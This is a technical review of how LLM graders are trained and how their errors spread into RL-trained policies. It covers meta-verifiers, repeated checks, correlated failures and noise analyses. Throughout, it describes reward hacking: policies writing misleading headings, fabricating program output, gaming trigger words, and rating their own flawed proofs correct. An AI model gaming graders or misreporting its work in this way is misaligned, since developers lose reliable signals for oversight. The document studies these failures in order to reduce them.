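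Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, give an example. A user asked for ads for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. Human annotators preferred answer B, mainly because answer A left out the product's name and ran past 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 chose B for those reasons. The smaller o3-mini also chose B, but it cited the emoji and a heading that described the ads as "Under 100 Characters". A policy trained against o3-mini could learn to write the heading and ignore the limit. (Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment". Elsewhere the term usually means that a model behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later, and their experiments don't test for that.)

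Training a grader on verdicts alone can make its reasons worse. Wang and colleagues broke human explanations into lists of separate reasons and measured the share that a grader reproduced. GRPO with a verdict-only reward lowered this share from 0.25 to 0.21 on general tasks and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing. The share of the grader's reasons in which it praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18 to 62 percent.

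*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a grader's right verdict came with reasons that missed the point of a reference explanation. Verdict-only training raised a 14-billion-parameter grader's accuracy on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, from 74.1 to 75.5 percent, but it also raised the share of right verdicts with such reasons from 40.0 to 46.9 percent. That share barely changed in an 8-billion-parameter grader, so verdict-only training does not always have this effect.

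The problem also appears in mathematics, where reasons are less a matter of taste. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models assess 888 expert-annotated proofs. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3 percent of the invalid proofs, but it rejected only 55.1 percent with an explanation that agreed with the expert's.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 adds a meta-verifier

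Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, tried to close this gap for written proofs. They collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for contest mathematics, favoring olympiads, team selection tests and recent problems that ask for a proof. A DeepSeek model wrote candidate proofs. Its first attempts were often short and error-prone, so the researchers had it revise them over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a random sample, giving 1 to complete and rigorous proofs, 0.5 to sound proofs with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to proofs with a fatal error.

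The grader reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It writes a summary of the issues it finds, followed by a score. At first, its reward was the absolute-error reward multiplied by a format check equal to 1 or 0. Shao and colleagues point out that this reward does not discourage the grader from inventing flaws.

They therefore trained a second grader, the *meta-verifier*, to assess the first one's analysis. It judges whether the reported issues are real and whether they justify the score. Experts rated a set of analyses 0, 0.5 or 1 on these points, and the meta-verifier learned by reinforcement learning to match their ratings. The first grader then trained with the reward

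$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's rating. The grader also trained on the experts' ratings of analyses, so the resulting model can do both jobs.

Because the two factors are multiplied, a judgment that correctly gives 0 to a proof labeled 0 but invents the flaw now earns nothing. An average of the factors would still have given it 0.5. The product also provides a training signal when the score reward doesn't. Even if all eight judgments in a group correctly give 0, one that names a real flaw can gain probability over one that invents a flaw.

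On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses' quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The meta-verifier had also supplied the reward, so some of the gain may come from analyses that exploit its mistakes. The accuracy of the grader's scores stayed the same, so this stage gives no evidence that the grader became a more accurate reward.

The meta-verifier is open to the same objection as the first grader, since its reward depends only on whether its rating matches the expert's. Shao and colleagues add no grader above it because reviewing a stated flaw is easier than finding one. That seems right for most flaws, although someone who can't follow a proof will often struggle to judge an objection to it.

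### Training the policy to assess its own proofs

The policy starts from the trained grader's parameters and learns to write proofs that the grader scores highly. Shao and colleagues noticed that when they asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even where the grader easily found flaws. They made the self-assessment part of the task. The policy writes a proof and then an analysis with its own score *s′*. With *s* as the grader's score for the proof, the reward is

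$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times \bigl[\,0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,R_{\text{meta}}\,\bigr]$$

The table shows the reward when the format is correct and the self-analysis receives the top rating.

| Grader's score for the proof | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the policy writes a wrong proof, it gets a reward of 0.24 if it admits the proof is wrong and 0 if it claims the proof is right. It can still gain much more by writing a better proof than by admitting that a bad one is wrong.

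However, *s* is the grader's score, which may be wrong. When the grader accepts a flawed proof, the policy receives a reward of 1 for calling the proof correct and 0.76 for scoring it 0. Suppose the grader accepts such a proof with probability *p* and otherwise scores it 0. The average reward is then *p* for claiming correctness and 0.24 + 0.52*p* for admitting the flaw. The reward therefore favors admitting the flaw only if *p* is below one half, meaning that the grader catches the flaw more than half the time.

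### Labels from repeated checks

As the policy improves, its errors become harder to spot, and the grader needs new labels to keep up. Each cycle trains the grader first and then the policy. From the second cycle on, the grader starts from a model that combines the grading and proving skills of the previous one. Experts labeled new proofs at first, with several of the grader's analyses to help them. In the last two cycles, an automatic procedure replaced them:

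1. The grader writes *n* independent analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each analysis that reports an issue *m* times. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of the assessments confirm it.
3. The procedure looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least *k* of them are valid, that score becomes the label. If no analysis contains a valid issue, the label is 1. Otherwise the researchers discard the proof or send it to experts.

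Shao and colleagues don't give values for *n*, *m* and *k*. As an illustration, take *n* = 64, the number of checks per proof that the finished system uses on competition problems. If each check finds a particular flaw with probability 0.05, the chance that at least one of 64 independent checks finds it is

$$1 - 0.95^{64} \approx 0.96$$

With eight checks the chance would be only 34 percent. If *k* were 3 and the meta-verifier confirmed every real flaw, 64 checks would label the proof flawed about 63 percent of the time, leave it unresolved about 34 percent, and wrongly label it correct about 4 percent.

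Repetition also makes false alarms more likely, so a grader that checks a proof many times and rejects it on any objection needs something to review the objections. If each check has a 1 percent chance of reporting a nonexistent flaw in a correct proof, there is a 47 percent chance that at least one of 64 checks will do so. If the meta-verifier screens out nine in ten of these false reports, the chance drops to 6 percent.

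*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses a similar division of labor. Its trained validator examines each proposed error 16 times to estimate the probability that the error is real. A developer can choose a rejection threshold that keeps false rejections below a given limit. The reported results use a threshold chosen on the same proofs used to measure performance, so they show the best available trade-off. A threshold fixed in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

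Rejecting a proof if any check reports a flaw works better than taking a majority vote. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared the two rules on 300 human-graded olympiad proofs in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. The first rule improved steadily with more checks. Majority voting hardly improved, because most checks miss a subtle flaw and outvote the few that find it. Their best method, which also examines halves and quarters of the proof separately, raised the share of wrong proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected from roughly 68 to 84 percent, but lowered the share of right proofs it accepted from 92 to 86 percent.

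### Who judged the results

| DeepSeekMath-V2 result | Judge |
|---|---|
| Quality of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 | The system's own meta-verifier |
| Better single-attempt proofs than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems | Majority vote over 8 analyses by the system's final grader |
| Better proofs after up to 8 attempts on 31 problems from the 2024 olympiad shortlist | Majority vote over 32 analyses by the same grader |
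| 5 of 6 problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO); 4 of 6, and part of a fifth, at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad; 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam exam | Mathematicians |

The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini favors DeepSeek's model because it was trained against versions of the same grader. Any errors it had learned to make that the grader misses would count as successes. A majority vote gives little protection, since a majority of checks will almost never find a flaw that each check has only a 5 percent chance of finding.

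The competition results are much stronger evidence. On the Putnam, an exam for undergraduates, the best human score was 90. The system started with 64 proofs per problem and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. The mathematicians assessed the highest-scoring proof for each problem. Shao and colleagues report that the fully solved problems passed every check, and that the model usually identified the real gaps in its other proofs. But the three competitions have only 24 problems in total, and passing 64 checks is a far stricter test than the grader's score in training.

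*QED* (2026), an open-source system for research mathematics, provides similar evidence about a grader that uses GPT-5.5. The grader accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs from 18 research projects, and experts in the relevant fields confirmed all 17. Because the sample is so small, the grader could still be wrong about up to roughly 16 percent of the proofs it accepts, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The figures also don't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.

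### Flaws that no check reports

A meta-verifier reviews the objections in a grader's analysis, so it has nothing to review when the grader calls a flawed proof complete. When experts supply the labels, the score reward penalizes this mistake because the grader's 1 differs from the expert's 0. The automatic procedure instead labels the proof 1, and training on that label teaches the grader to accept the flaw more reliably.

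More checks help only with flaws that the grader can detect at least some of the time. The 96 percent figure assumes that every flaw has a 5 percent chance of detection per check. Suppose instead that half of all flaws have a 10 percent chance and the other half have none. The average is still 5 percent, but 64 checks, or even a thousand, would find only about half of the flaws.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) works out the general case. Let α be the probability that one check accepts a particular wrong answer. If α varies between answers, the probability that a random wrong answer passes *k* checks is the average of $\alpha^k$. This is larger than the *k*th power of the average α, because the errors that survive the early checks are mostly the ones this grader tends to miss. In Han's example, half of all answers are right, a single check accepts 30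 percent of the wrong ones, and two checks of the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. After ten checks, 1.8 percent of accepted answers are wrong under the correlated model, compared with about 6 in a million if the checks were independent.

If some errors always pass, there is a limit that no number of checks can exceed. With *p* as the share of answers that are right and *b* as the share of wrong answers that always pass, the share of accepted answers that are right is at most

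$$\frac{p}{p + (1 - p)\,b}$$

This assumes that right answers always pass too. With *b* = 0.1, the limit is 91 percent when half the answers are right, but only 53 percent when a tenth are. Han tests the theory on simulated data, so the tests don't show how large the effect is in real graders.

Kong and colleagues' results suggest that a grader repeats many of its errors when it checks the same proof again. In a single pass, their trained grader accepted 81.4 percent of valid proofs and rejected 77.0 percent of invalid ones. They then accepted a proof only if all eight passes accepted it. If the passes had erred independently at those rates, the grader would have rejected nearly all invalid proofs and accepted only about 19 percent of valid ones. It actually rejected 85.0 percent of invalid proofs and accepted 79.4 percent of valid ones, because the passes mostly agreed with each other, even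 when they were wrong.

Kong and colleagues also examined which kinds of flaws graders miss. Of the 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, 99 had errors of reasoning, such as an unjustified leap, or of structure, such as an incomplete argument. GPT-5.5 made few structural errors in its own proofs but often missed them in other proofs, so a model can avoid a kind of mistake without reliably detecting it.

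Han recommends checking with a different model family, or with tools and outside evidence, instead of adding more checks of the same kind. In DeepSeekMath-V2, the grader, the meta-verifier and the policy are closely related models, and each cycle's policy starts from the grader, so they probably miss more of the same errors than unrelated models would.

### Rewarding reasons against a reference

A reference explanation can reveal what a grader left out. Kong and colleagues used expert analyses as references when training their proof grader. For each proof, gpt-oss-120b compared the grader's analysis with the expert's and rewarded the grader for reaching the same verdict, finding the same errors and explaining them soundly. On 94 held-out proofs, a verdict-only reward raised the share of invalid proofs that the grader rejected from 51.6 to 67.3 percent, and the reward that included reasons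 raised it to 72.1 percent. The 4.8-point difference between the two rewards amounts to only a few proofs.

The mix of training proofs made a bigger difference. Experts had mostly annotated difficult proofs, many of them wrong, and adding more of these made the grader reject more proofs, both valid and invalid. It accepted only 56.8 percent of valid proofs. Adding about 1,200 repaired, correct proofs raised that to 81.4 percent. The excessive rejection looks like a milder form of guessing the common label, and rewarding reasons had not prevented it.

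For questions without a provable answer, Wang and colleagues used lists of human reasons. Their reward is zero if the verdict is wrong. Otherwise it is the *average precision* of the grader's list of reasons, which is higher when reasons that match the human ones come early. Suppose the human list has four reasons and the grader matches two, in first and third place on its own list. Precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the reward is (1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. If the matches were in third and fifth place, the reward would be about 0.18.

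This reward doesn't penalize unmatched reasons that come after the last match, so a grader can add invented criticisms at the end of its list. DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier catches invented flaws but not omissions, which this reward discourages.

With this reward, the share of human reasons that the grader reproduced rose from 0.25 to 0.37 on general tasks, but only from 0.24 to 0.25 on creative writing. For the larger of two graders, average accuracy on two benchmarks rose from 80.3 percent with verdict-only training to 84.6 percent with this reward. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the grader wrote good reasons followed by verdicts that contradicted them.

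They also trained a policy against each version of the larger grader and tested it on Arena Hard v2, which uses a language model as the judge. On creative writing, the policy trained with the reason-trained grader scored 69.1, and the one trained with the verdict-only grader scored 62.0. On hard prompts, the scores were 21.2 and 19.1, with overlapping confidence intervals.

Lai and colleagues gave a grader a reward of 1 only when its verdict was right and gpt-oss-120b judged that its reasons matched a reference explanation. For the 14-billion-parameter grader, the share of right verdicts with mismatched reasons was 29.2 percent after this training, compared with 46.9 percent after training on verdicts alone. They then trained Qwen3-8B as a policy against several graders. The table shows its average score over eight benchmarks, which was 53.9 before this training.

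| Grader used as the reward | 8B grader | 14B grader |
|---|---|---|
| Without grader training | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 59.7 | 61.7 |

Graders trained only on verdicts were no more useful as rewards than the untrained models they started from. Training on reasons helped by 1.6 and 2.6 points. But almost all of the policy's improvement came from chat benchmarks judged by language models, which may share some of the grader's preferences. With the best grader, the policy's score on WildBench rose from 72.8 to 92.6, while its scores on mathematics, science and code all fell slightly.

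### Rewarding reasons without a reference

*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) scores a grader's reasons without a reference explanation. A program breaks the grader's explanation into claims. One score measures whether the evidence supports the claims, and a claim counts as no more reliable than the weakest claim it depends on. A second measures how well the explanation covers up to six important issues, which a language model lists after reading the answers but not the explanation. A third measures whether the supported claims are enough to justify the verdict. The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three, so scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, whereas their average would be 0.63.

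Sun and colleagues used these scores to choose examples for imitation and DPO, not as a reward for reinforcement learning. In about 3,000 of their 8,000 preference pairs, both judgments reach the correct verdict but one gives better reasons. Adding such pairs raised the share of cases that a Llama grader got right in both orders from 46.7 to 52.9 percent on RM-Bench and from 39.1 to 42.6 percent on JudgeBench.

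They also tested whether the reasons depend on the answers. They edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important issue, then checked whether the explanation changed accordingly. Their training raised the share that did from 64.5 to 88.9 percent for Llama and from 87.2 to 93.4 percent for Qwen. This is better evidence than a high quality score, because a stock explanation would fail the test. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it still doesn't show that the stated reasons cause the verdict. The coverage score also misses any issues overlooked by the model that lists them.

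For images, a rule can check part of the grader's explanation. In *OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the grader draws a box around the region where an image fails to match its description. The reward is the area shared by this box and the labeled box, divided by the total area they cover. A box that contains the labeled box but is twice as large earns 0.5. This check worked about as well as having a model compare written explanations, and it took a thousandth of the time. One grader's benchmark score rose from 65.4 percent to 67.1 percent with the box check and to 67.0 percent with the model comparison. The box shows where the error is but not what it is, so a grader can still mark the right place for the wrong reason.

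Zhang and colleagues found that a combined reward, which counts the box only when the verdict is right, barely improved verdicts, and that treating verdicts and boxes as separate tasks with separate rewards worked better. They argue that the grader learns nothing about reasons from a combined reward whenever its verdict is wrong. This is probably only part of the explanation, since their graders started at about 65 percent accuracy and combined rewards worked for Wang, Lai and their colleagues.

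### When the reference is wrong

Good reference explanations are scarce. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write most of theirs, often after showing it the correct verdict. Gemini 3 Pro also judged whether other models' reasons matched these references. Its own mismatch rate on HelpSteer3 was 5.6 percent, the lowest of any model tested, compared with 11.7 percent for GPT-5. At least part of that lead probably comes from Gemini 3 Pro agreeing with itself. A grader trained on such references may learn to favor the kinds of arguments the reference model produces, and may lose reward for giving a valid reason that the reference omits.

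Experts also miss errors. Huang and colleagues reviewed cases in which a model had rejected a proof that human graders had marked fully correct. Of 20 such rejections by GPT-5, 9 were for a critical error that the human graders had overlooked, 9 were for minor errors, and 2 were baseless. For Gemini 3 Pro, 8 of 10 were for a critical error. The much weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B was wrong in 18 of 20. Many of a strong grader's apparent false rejections are therefore errors in the labels, and training on those labels would penalize the grader for finding real flaws.

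## How errors pass from the labels to the grader to the policy

A wrong label affects the policy only through the grader. Simple arithmetic shows when the grader removes label errors, when it makes them worse, and how training the policy affects the errors that remain.

### What the grader learns from inconsistent labels

A grader may be unable to tell apart answers that the label source scores differently. On a scale from 0 to 9, for example, 40 percent of these answers might have the label 2, 25 percent the label 6 and 35 percent the label 9. The grader then does best by giving them all the verdict *s* with the highest average reward, and that verdict depends on the reward formula.

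Under a right-or-wrong reward, the average reward is the share of labels equal to *s*, so a fully optimized grader gives the most common label, 2. Under the absolute-error reward, raising *s* by a point brings it closer to the labels above it and takes it further from the others. This pays as long as more than half of the labels are higher, so the grader ends at the median, 6. For squared error, with *m* as the mean label, the average splits into two parts:

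$$E\bigl[(s - s^*)^2\bigr] = \text{Var}(s^*) + (s - m)^2$$

The verdict affects only the second part, so the grader outputs the whole number closest to the mean. The mean here is 5.45, so it outputs 5, even though none of the labels was 5.

When labels only accept or reject, all three formulas reward a grader most for always giving the majority verdict. Suppose the label source approves a certain kind of bad answer 40 percent of the time. A grader that always rejects it agrees with 60 percent of the labels, one that always accepts it agrees with 40 percent, and one that varies its verdict falls in between. The fully optimized grader therefore always rejects it, which removes the error. But if the label source approves the bad answer 60 percent of the time, the grader learns to accept it every time. Both graders agree with 60 percent of the labels on these answers, so a developer can't tell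 from static accuracy whether the grader has corrected the label source's mistake or now makes it every time.

This assumes that the grader cannot predict the individual labels. If the label source approves the bad answer only when it is long, a grader that can detect length can reproduce all of those mistakes. A more capable grader may therefore copy more of its label source's systematic errors than a weaker one, which has to average over them. The training method also matters, because a grader trained by supervised learning to output a probability would score the first kind of answer near 0.4, giving the policy a middling reward.

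In practice, training also stops before the grader is fully optimized. In GRPO, all the verdicts in a group share one label, so a wrong label swaps the rewards for approving and rejecting, which reverses every advantage. When 40 percent of the labels are "approve", the average push toward rejecting is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 times as strong as it would be with unanimous labels. If the labels are almost evenly split, training may end before the grader moves away from the verdict it originally favored.

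### From the test answers to the policy's answers

Developers measure a grader's error rate on a fixed set of answers, but the policy will write different ones. Let μ(*y*) be the probability of an answer *y* in the test set, π(*y*) its probability under the policy, and *e*(*y*) the chance that the grader misjudges it. Multiplying and dividing by μ(*y*) gives

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,e(y) \;=\; \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,\mu(y)\,e(y) \;\le\; \max_y \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)} \;\times\; \sum_y \mu(y)\,e(y)$$

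The error rate on the policy's answers (the left side) is therefore at most the static error rate (the last sum) times the largest *density ratio*, which is the largest factor by which the policy makes any answer more common. With a static error rate of 2 percent and a ratio of 3, the grader misjudges at most 6 percent of the policy's answers. With a ratio of 50, the limit is 100 percent, which guarantees nothing. The error rate can reach this limit if the misjudged 2 percent make up one kind of answer and the policy writes only that kind, making it 50 times as common.

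Ratios of this size are easy to reach, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the pieces of text a model generates one at a time. If training makes each of 200 tokens just 2 percent more likely, the whole answer becomes about 52 times as likely (1.02²⁰⁰). If the policy writes an answer that could never have appeared in the test set, the ratio is infinite.

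The policy could also move toward answers that the grader judges accurately, so the bound doesn't predict what will happen. But large increases do occur. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on errors in automatic rewards, describes a grader without reference answers that rejected 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers. That share fell to 17 percent as the model writing the answers got stronger.

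A checker's error rate at the start of training can be a poor guide to how well training will go. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a correct checker with errors they added deliberately. One version also accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly all of the policy's wrong answers, and real progress stalled. They then halved the range of accepted errors by keeping only those on one side of the right answer. This checker made strictly fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse, probably because it pushed the model steadily toward answers that were too high or too low.

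### What training selects

How the policy's answers shift depends on what the grader accepts. A simple model of training sorts the answers into types and multiplies each type's share by a factor that grows with its acceptance rate *a*:

$$\text{new share}_i = \frac{\text{share}_i\; e^{\,w a_i}}{\sum_j \text{share}_j\; e^{\,w a_j}}$$

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives an update of this form for a training step that maximizes reward minus a penalty on the KL divergence from the current policy. The weight *w* measures how strong the step is. Weights add up over steps, so five steps of weight 1 have the same effect as one step of weight 5.

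Suppose 2 percent of the policy's answers are correct and the grader accepts 95 percent of them. Another 4 percent are an exploit, a kind of wrong answer that the grader accepts 70 percent of the time. The remaining 94 percent are other wrong answers, and it accepts 5 percent of those. At a total weight of 5, the factors are $e^{4.75}$ ≈ 115.6 for correct answers, $e^{3.5}$ ≈ 33.1 for the exploit and $e^{0.25}$ ≈ 1.28 for the rest. Multiplying the starting shares by these factors gives 2.31, 1.32 and 1.21, which rescale to about 48 percent correct answers, 27 percent exploit and 25 percent other wrong answers.

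The table adds two variations. In the first, none of the policy's answers are correct at the start, and 96 percent are wrong answers other than exploits. In the second, the grader accepts 70 percent of correct answers and 95 percent of exploits. Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers, exploits and other wrong answers.

| Total weight | Grader prefers correct answers | No correct answers at the start | Grader prefers the exploit |
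|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 / 4 / 94 | 0 / 4 / 96 | 2 / 4 / 94 |
| 2 | 10 / 12 / 78 | 0 / 13 / 87 | 6 / 19 / 75 |
| 5 | 48 / 27 / 25 | 0 / 52 / 48 | 10 / 71 / 19 |
| 10 | 85 / 14 / <1 | 0 / 97 / 3 | 4 / 96 / <1 |

In the first case, the exploit's share of the policy's answers grows almost sevenfold, even though the grader scores correct answers higher. The share peaks at just under 28 percent shortly after weight 5, then falls as correct answers replace the exploit. The grader never changes, but its false-positive rate on the policy's answers rises from 8 percent to 39 percent by weight 5, because exploits make up a growing share of the wrong answers.

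There are no correct answers at the start to compete with the exploit, which reaches about 52 percent at weight 5. The average reward rises from 0.08 to 0.39, although no answer is correct. On very hard questions, even an initially rare exploit that the grader often rejects can become dominant.

When the grader scores the exploit above a correct answer, the share of correct answers rises to about 10 percent and then falls, while the reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues measured a curve of the same shape.

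If the grader accepts two types of answer equally often, the formula leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) describe this kind of training in *Wrong the Same Way* as a filter that makes accepted answers more common without changing the mix among them. The share of errors among the policy's accepted answers would then be the same as in the model it started as.

GRPO without a KL penalty, which many developers now use, puts rare answers at a greater disadvantage. In a minimal policy with one adjustable parameter per answer type, the gradient raises each parameter at a rate equal to the type's share times its acceptance rate minus the average acceptance rate. The average is 0.094 at the start of the first case, so the rate is 0.02 × (0.95 − 0.094) ≈ 0.017 for correct answers and 0.04 × (0.70 − 0.094) ≈ 0.024 for the exploit. The exploit therefore becomes more common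 relative to correct answers at first, even though the grader accepts it less often, because the policy already writes it twice as often.

### Why random errors average out

Egashira and colleagues call an error *random* if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and *systematic* if it also depends on the question or on what the answer contains. If a grader's errors are random and it accepts 90 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones, any right answer gets an average reward of 0.90 and any wrong answer gets 0.05. The policy will sometimes get a reward for a wrong answer, but the grader will usually reject that answer the next time. Because all wrong answers get the same average reward, the policy can raise its reward over many samples only by being right more often.

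A systematic error persists as the policy writes more samples. If the grader accepts one kind of wrong answer 70 percent of the time, that kind still earns an average reward of 0.70.

Rad and colleagues worked out what random errors do to GRPO. The result depends on the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, a quantity called Youden's index, or *J*. With *p* as the share of wrong answers, η as the learning rate and σ as the standard deviation of the rewards, their simplest model gives

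$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\;p^2(1-p)^2$$

If *J* is positive, the policy's share of wrong answers falls toward zero, as long as it gives some correct answers at the start. If *J* is zero, training favors neither correct nor wrong answers, and if *J* is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. Random errors that leave *J* positive change only the speed of training. At *J* = 0.5, the policy needs roughly twice as many steps to reach the same result as it would without errors.

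The formula is unreliable as a forecast when errors are systematic. In the last column of the table above, *J* starts at 0.61, which would lead to perfect accuracy if the errors were random, but the exploit ends up making up 96 percent of answers. *J* falls as exploits replace the other wrong answers, and the share of correct answers peaks when *J* reaches zero. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that change during training, but *J* then shows only whether accuracy is currently rising or falling.

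In their own experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model trained to write Python switched from improving to declining at about *J* = 0, as predicted. But developers train for a limited number of steps, so a model that learns more slowly ends up less accurate. Gupta and Joshi list a score of 20.8 for Rad and colleagues' run without noise. At *J* = 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

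Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) report the most optimistic results in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems and, with a fixed probability for each problem, reversed the test results of all the model's answers. At noise rates up to 20 percent, the average score late in training stayed within 1 point of the 89.0 reached without noise, and at 30 percent it stayed within about 2 points. The scores come from only 90 problems, and at 20 percent noise the data are still compatible with a loss of 2.9 points.

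Reversing a whole group is a mild form of noise. It turns every advantage into its negative, so if it happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is (1 − 2*p*) times the correct one, or 60 percent of it at 20 percent noise. Plesner and colleagues also tried noise that affects only some of the results in a group. The table gives the final score, mostly from one or two runs per setting.

| What the noise reverses, with probability 10% | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
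|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| All results for all answers in the group | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| One test's result for all answers in the group | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| All results for one answer | 86.3 | 83.5 |
| A single result | 85.2 | 86.4 |

Noise does more damage when it reverses each answer's result separately than when it reverses a whole group's, perhaps because of how it affects groups of wrong answers. If all eight answers in a group fail every test, reversing the whole group makes them all pass, so their rewards are still equal and the policy isn't updated. If each answer has its own 10 percent chance of a reversal, a wrong answer will often be the only one in its group to pass, and GRPO then updates the policy strongly toward it. These updates have no common direction, but they add a lot of random movement that the policy has to unlearn.

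The two kinds of noise correspond roughly to the two levels of training. When the grader is being trained, a wrong label reverses the rewards of a whole group of verdicts, so the mild results are the better guide to random label errors. The grader judges each of the policy's answers separately, so its random errors are more like the harmful kind of noise. The mild results are too optimistic about label errors, though, because Plesner and colleagues drew the noise afresh each time a problem came up, whereas a wrong label stays wrong every time the grader trains on it.

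Models also differ in how well they tolerate random errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 percent on a set of competition problems after training with rewards reversed on 40 percent of the questions, compared with 75.9 percent without any reversals. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30 percent of the questions, although *J* is still 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning.

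Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, the policy's score peaked at 87.1, close to the clean run's 90.0. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, it peaked at 70.4 and then fell to 65.2, while the scores the grader gave kept rising. Both graders accepted more than 90 percent of the correct results, but the smaller one accepted more incorrect ones. Each result comes from a single run, and the two graders differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show which of the smaller grader's errors lowered the policy's score. But 10 percent random noise of the kind in the table never produced a drop this large.

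### When errors have a pattern

Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments provide the most controlled evidence on patterned errors. When their checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write code that it couldn't run and to make up the output. Its accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, against 85.6 percent with the correct checker, by Gupta and Joshi's figures. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and then mostly did the arithmetic properly, and accuracy stopped rising at 64.3 percent.

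Both words earned a full reward every time, so the difference must come from the behavior that went with them. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. For each phrase, they measured whether the answers containing it were better or worse than the model's other answers to the same question. Accuracy collapsed if the phrase was common at the start and came with worse answers, but reached a plateau if it came with better answers. Phrases that were rare and came with worse answers usually disappeared before the policy could learn to exploit them.

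Systematic false rejections did much less harm, because the policy can learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found almost no harm from persistent false acceptances in real software tests. MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, has about three tests per task, and some wrong programs pass them every time. Zhang trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with these tests as the reward and another with a later set of about 105 tests per task. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On new problems, the copy trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher, and the data rule out a difference above 0.75 points at the usual confidence level.

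Zhang checked all 2,821 accepted programs that failed the stronger tests and found that about 48 percent were definitely wrong, so the policy was being rewarded for real mistakes. But their share didn't grow over 400 steps, or when training continued to 800. Most of the wrong programs were ones the untrained model already wrote. By sampling 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and running both sets of tests, Zhang could predict which tasks would reward wrong code, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The models were small and the runs were short, so a stronger policy might still learn to use the same gaps in the tests.

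Li and colleagues offer an explanation for why a persistent error can be harmless in one experiment and disastrous in another. They trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer but kept the number of accepted wrong answers per problem at one.

Before training, 12.8 percent of the accepted probability was on wrong answers. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training cut this share to 2.5 percent. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16.0 percent on average. That average depends heavily on one run out of ten, which reached 56 percent, and the median was 11 percent. But with a learning rate three times as high, the share rose in all ten runs, by 60 points on average.

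The effect comes from shared parameters. If the checker accepts 37 on one problem, training makes 37 more likely on every problem, because they all use the same parameters. Each rejection has the opposite effect. Roughly, a wrong answer spreads if the share of problems where the checker accepts it, weighted by how often the policy gives that answer on each problem, is higher than the policy's overall pass rate. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own parameters, the number of problems sharing an error no longer mattered.

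This would fit Zhang's result, because a gap in the tests for one task usually lets through a program that is useless for the others. A trained grader is more likely to have weaknesses that apply to every task, such as scoring confident openings too highly. Gupta and Joshi describe a run against a language-model grader in which 94 percent of the policy's outputs became just "Thought Process:". Which errors a developer fixes therefore matters as much as how many. In Li and colleagues' experiments, two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to accuracies that differed by up to 38 points.

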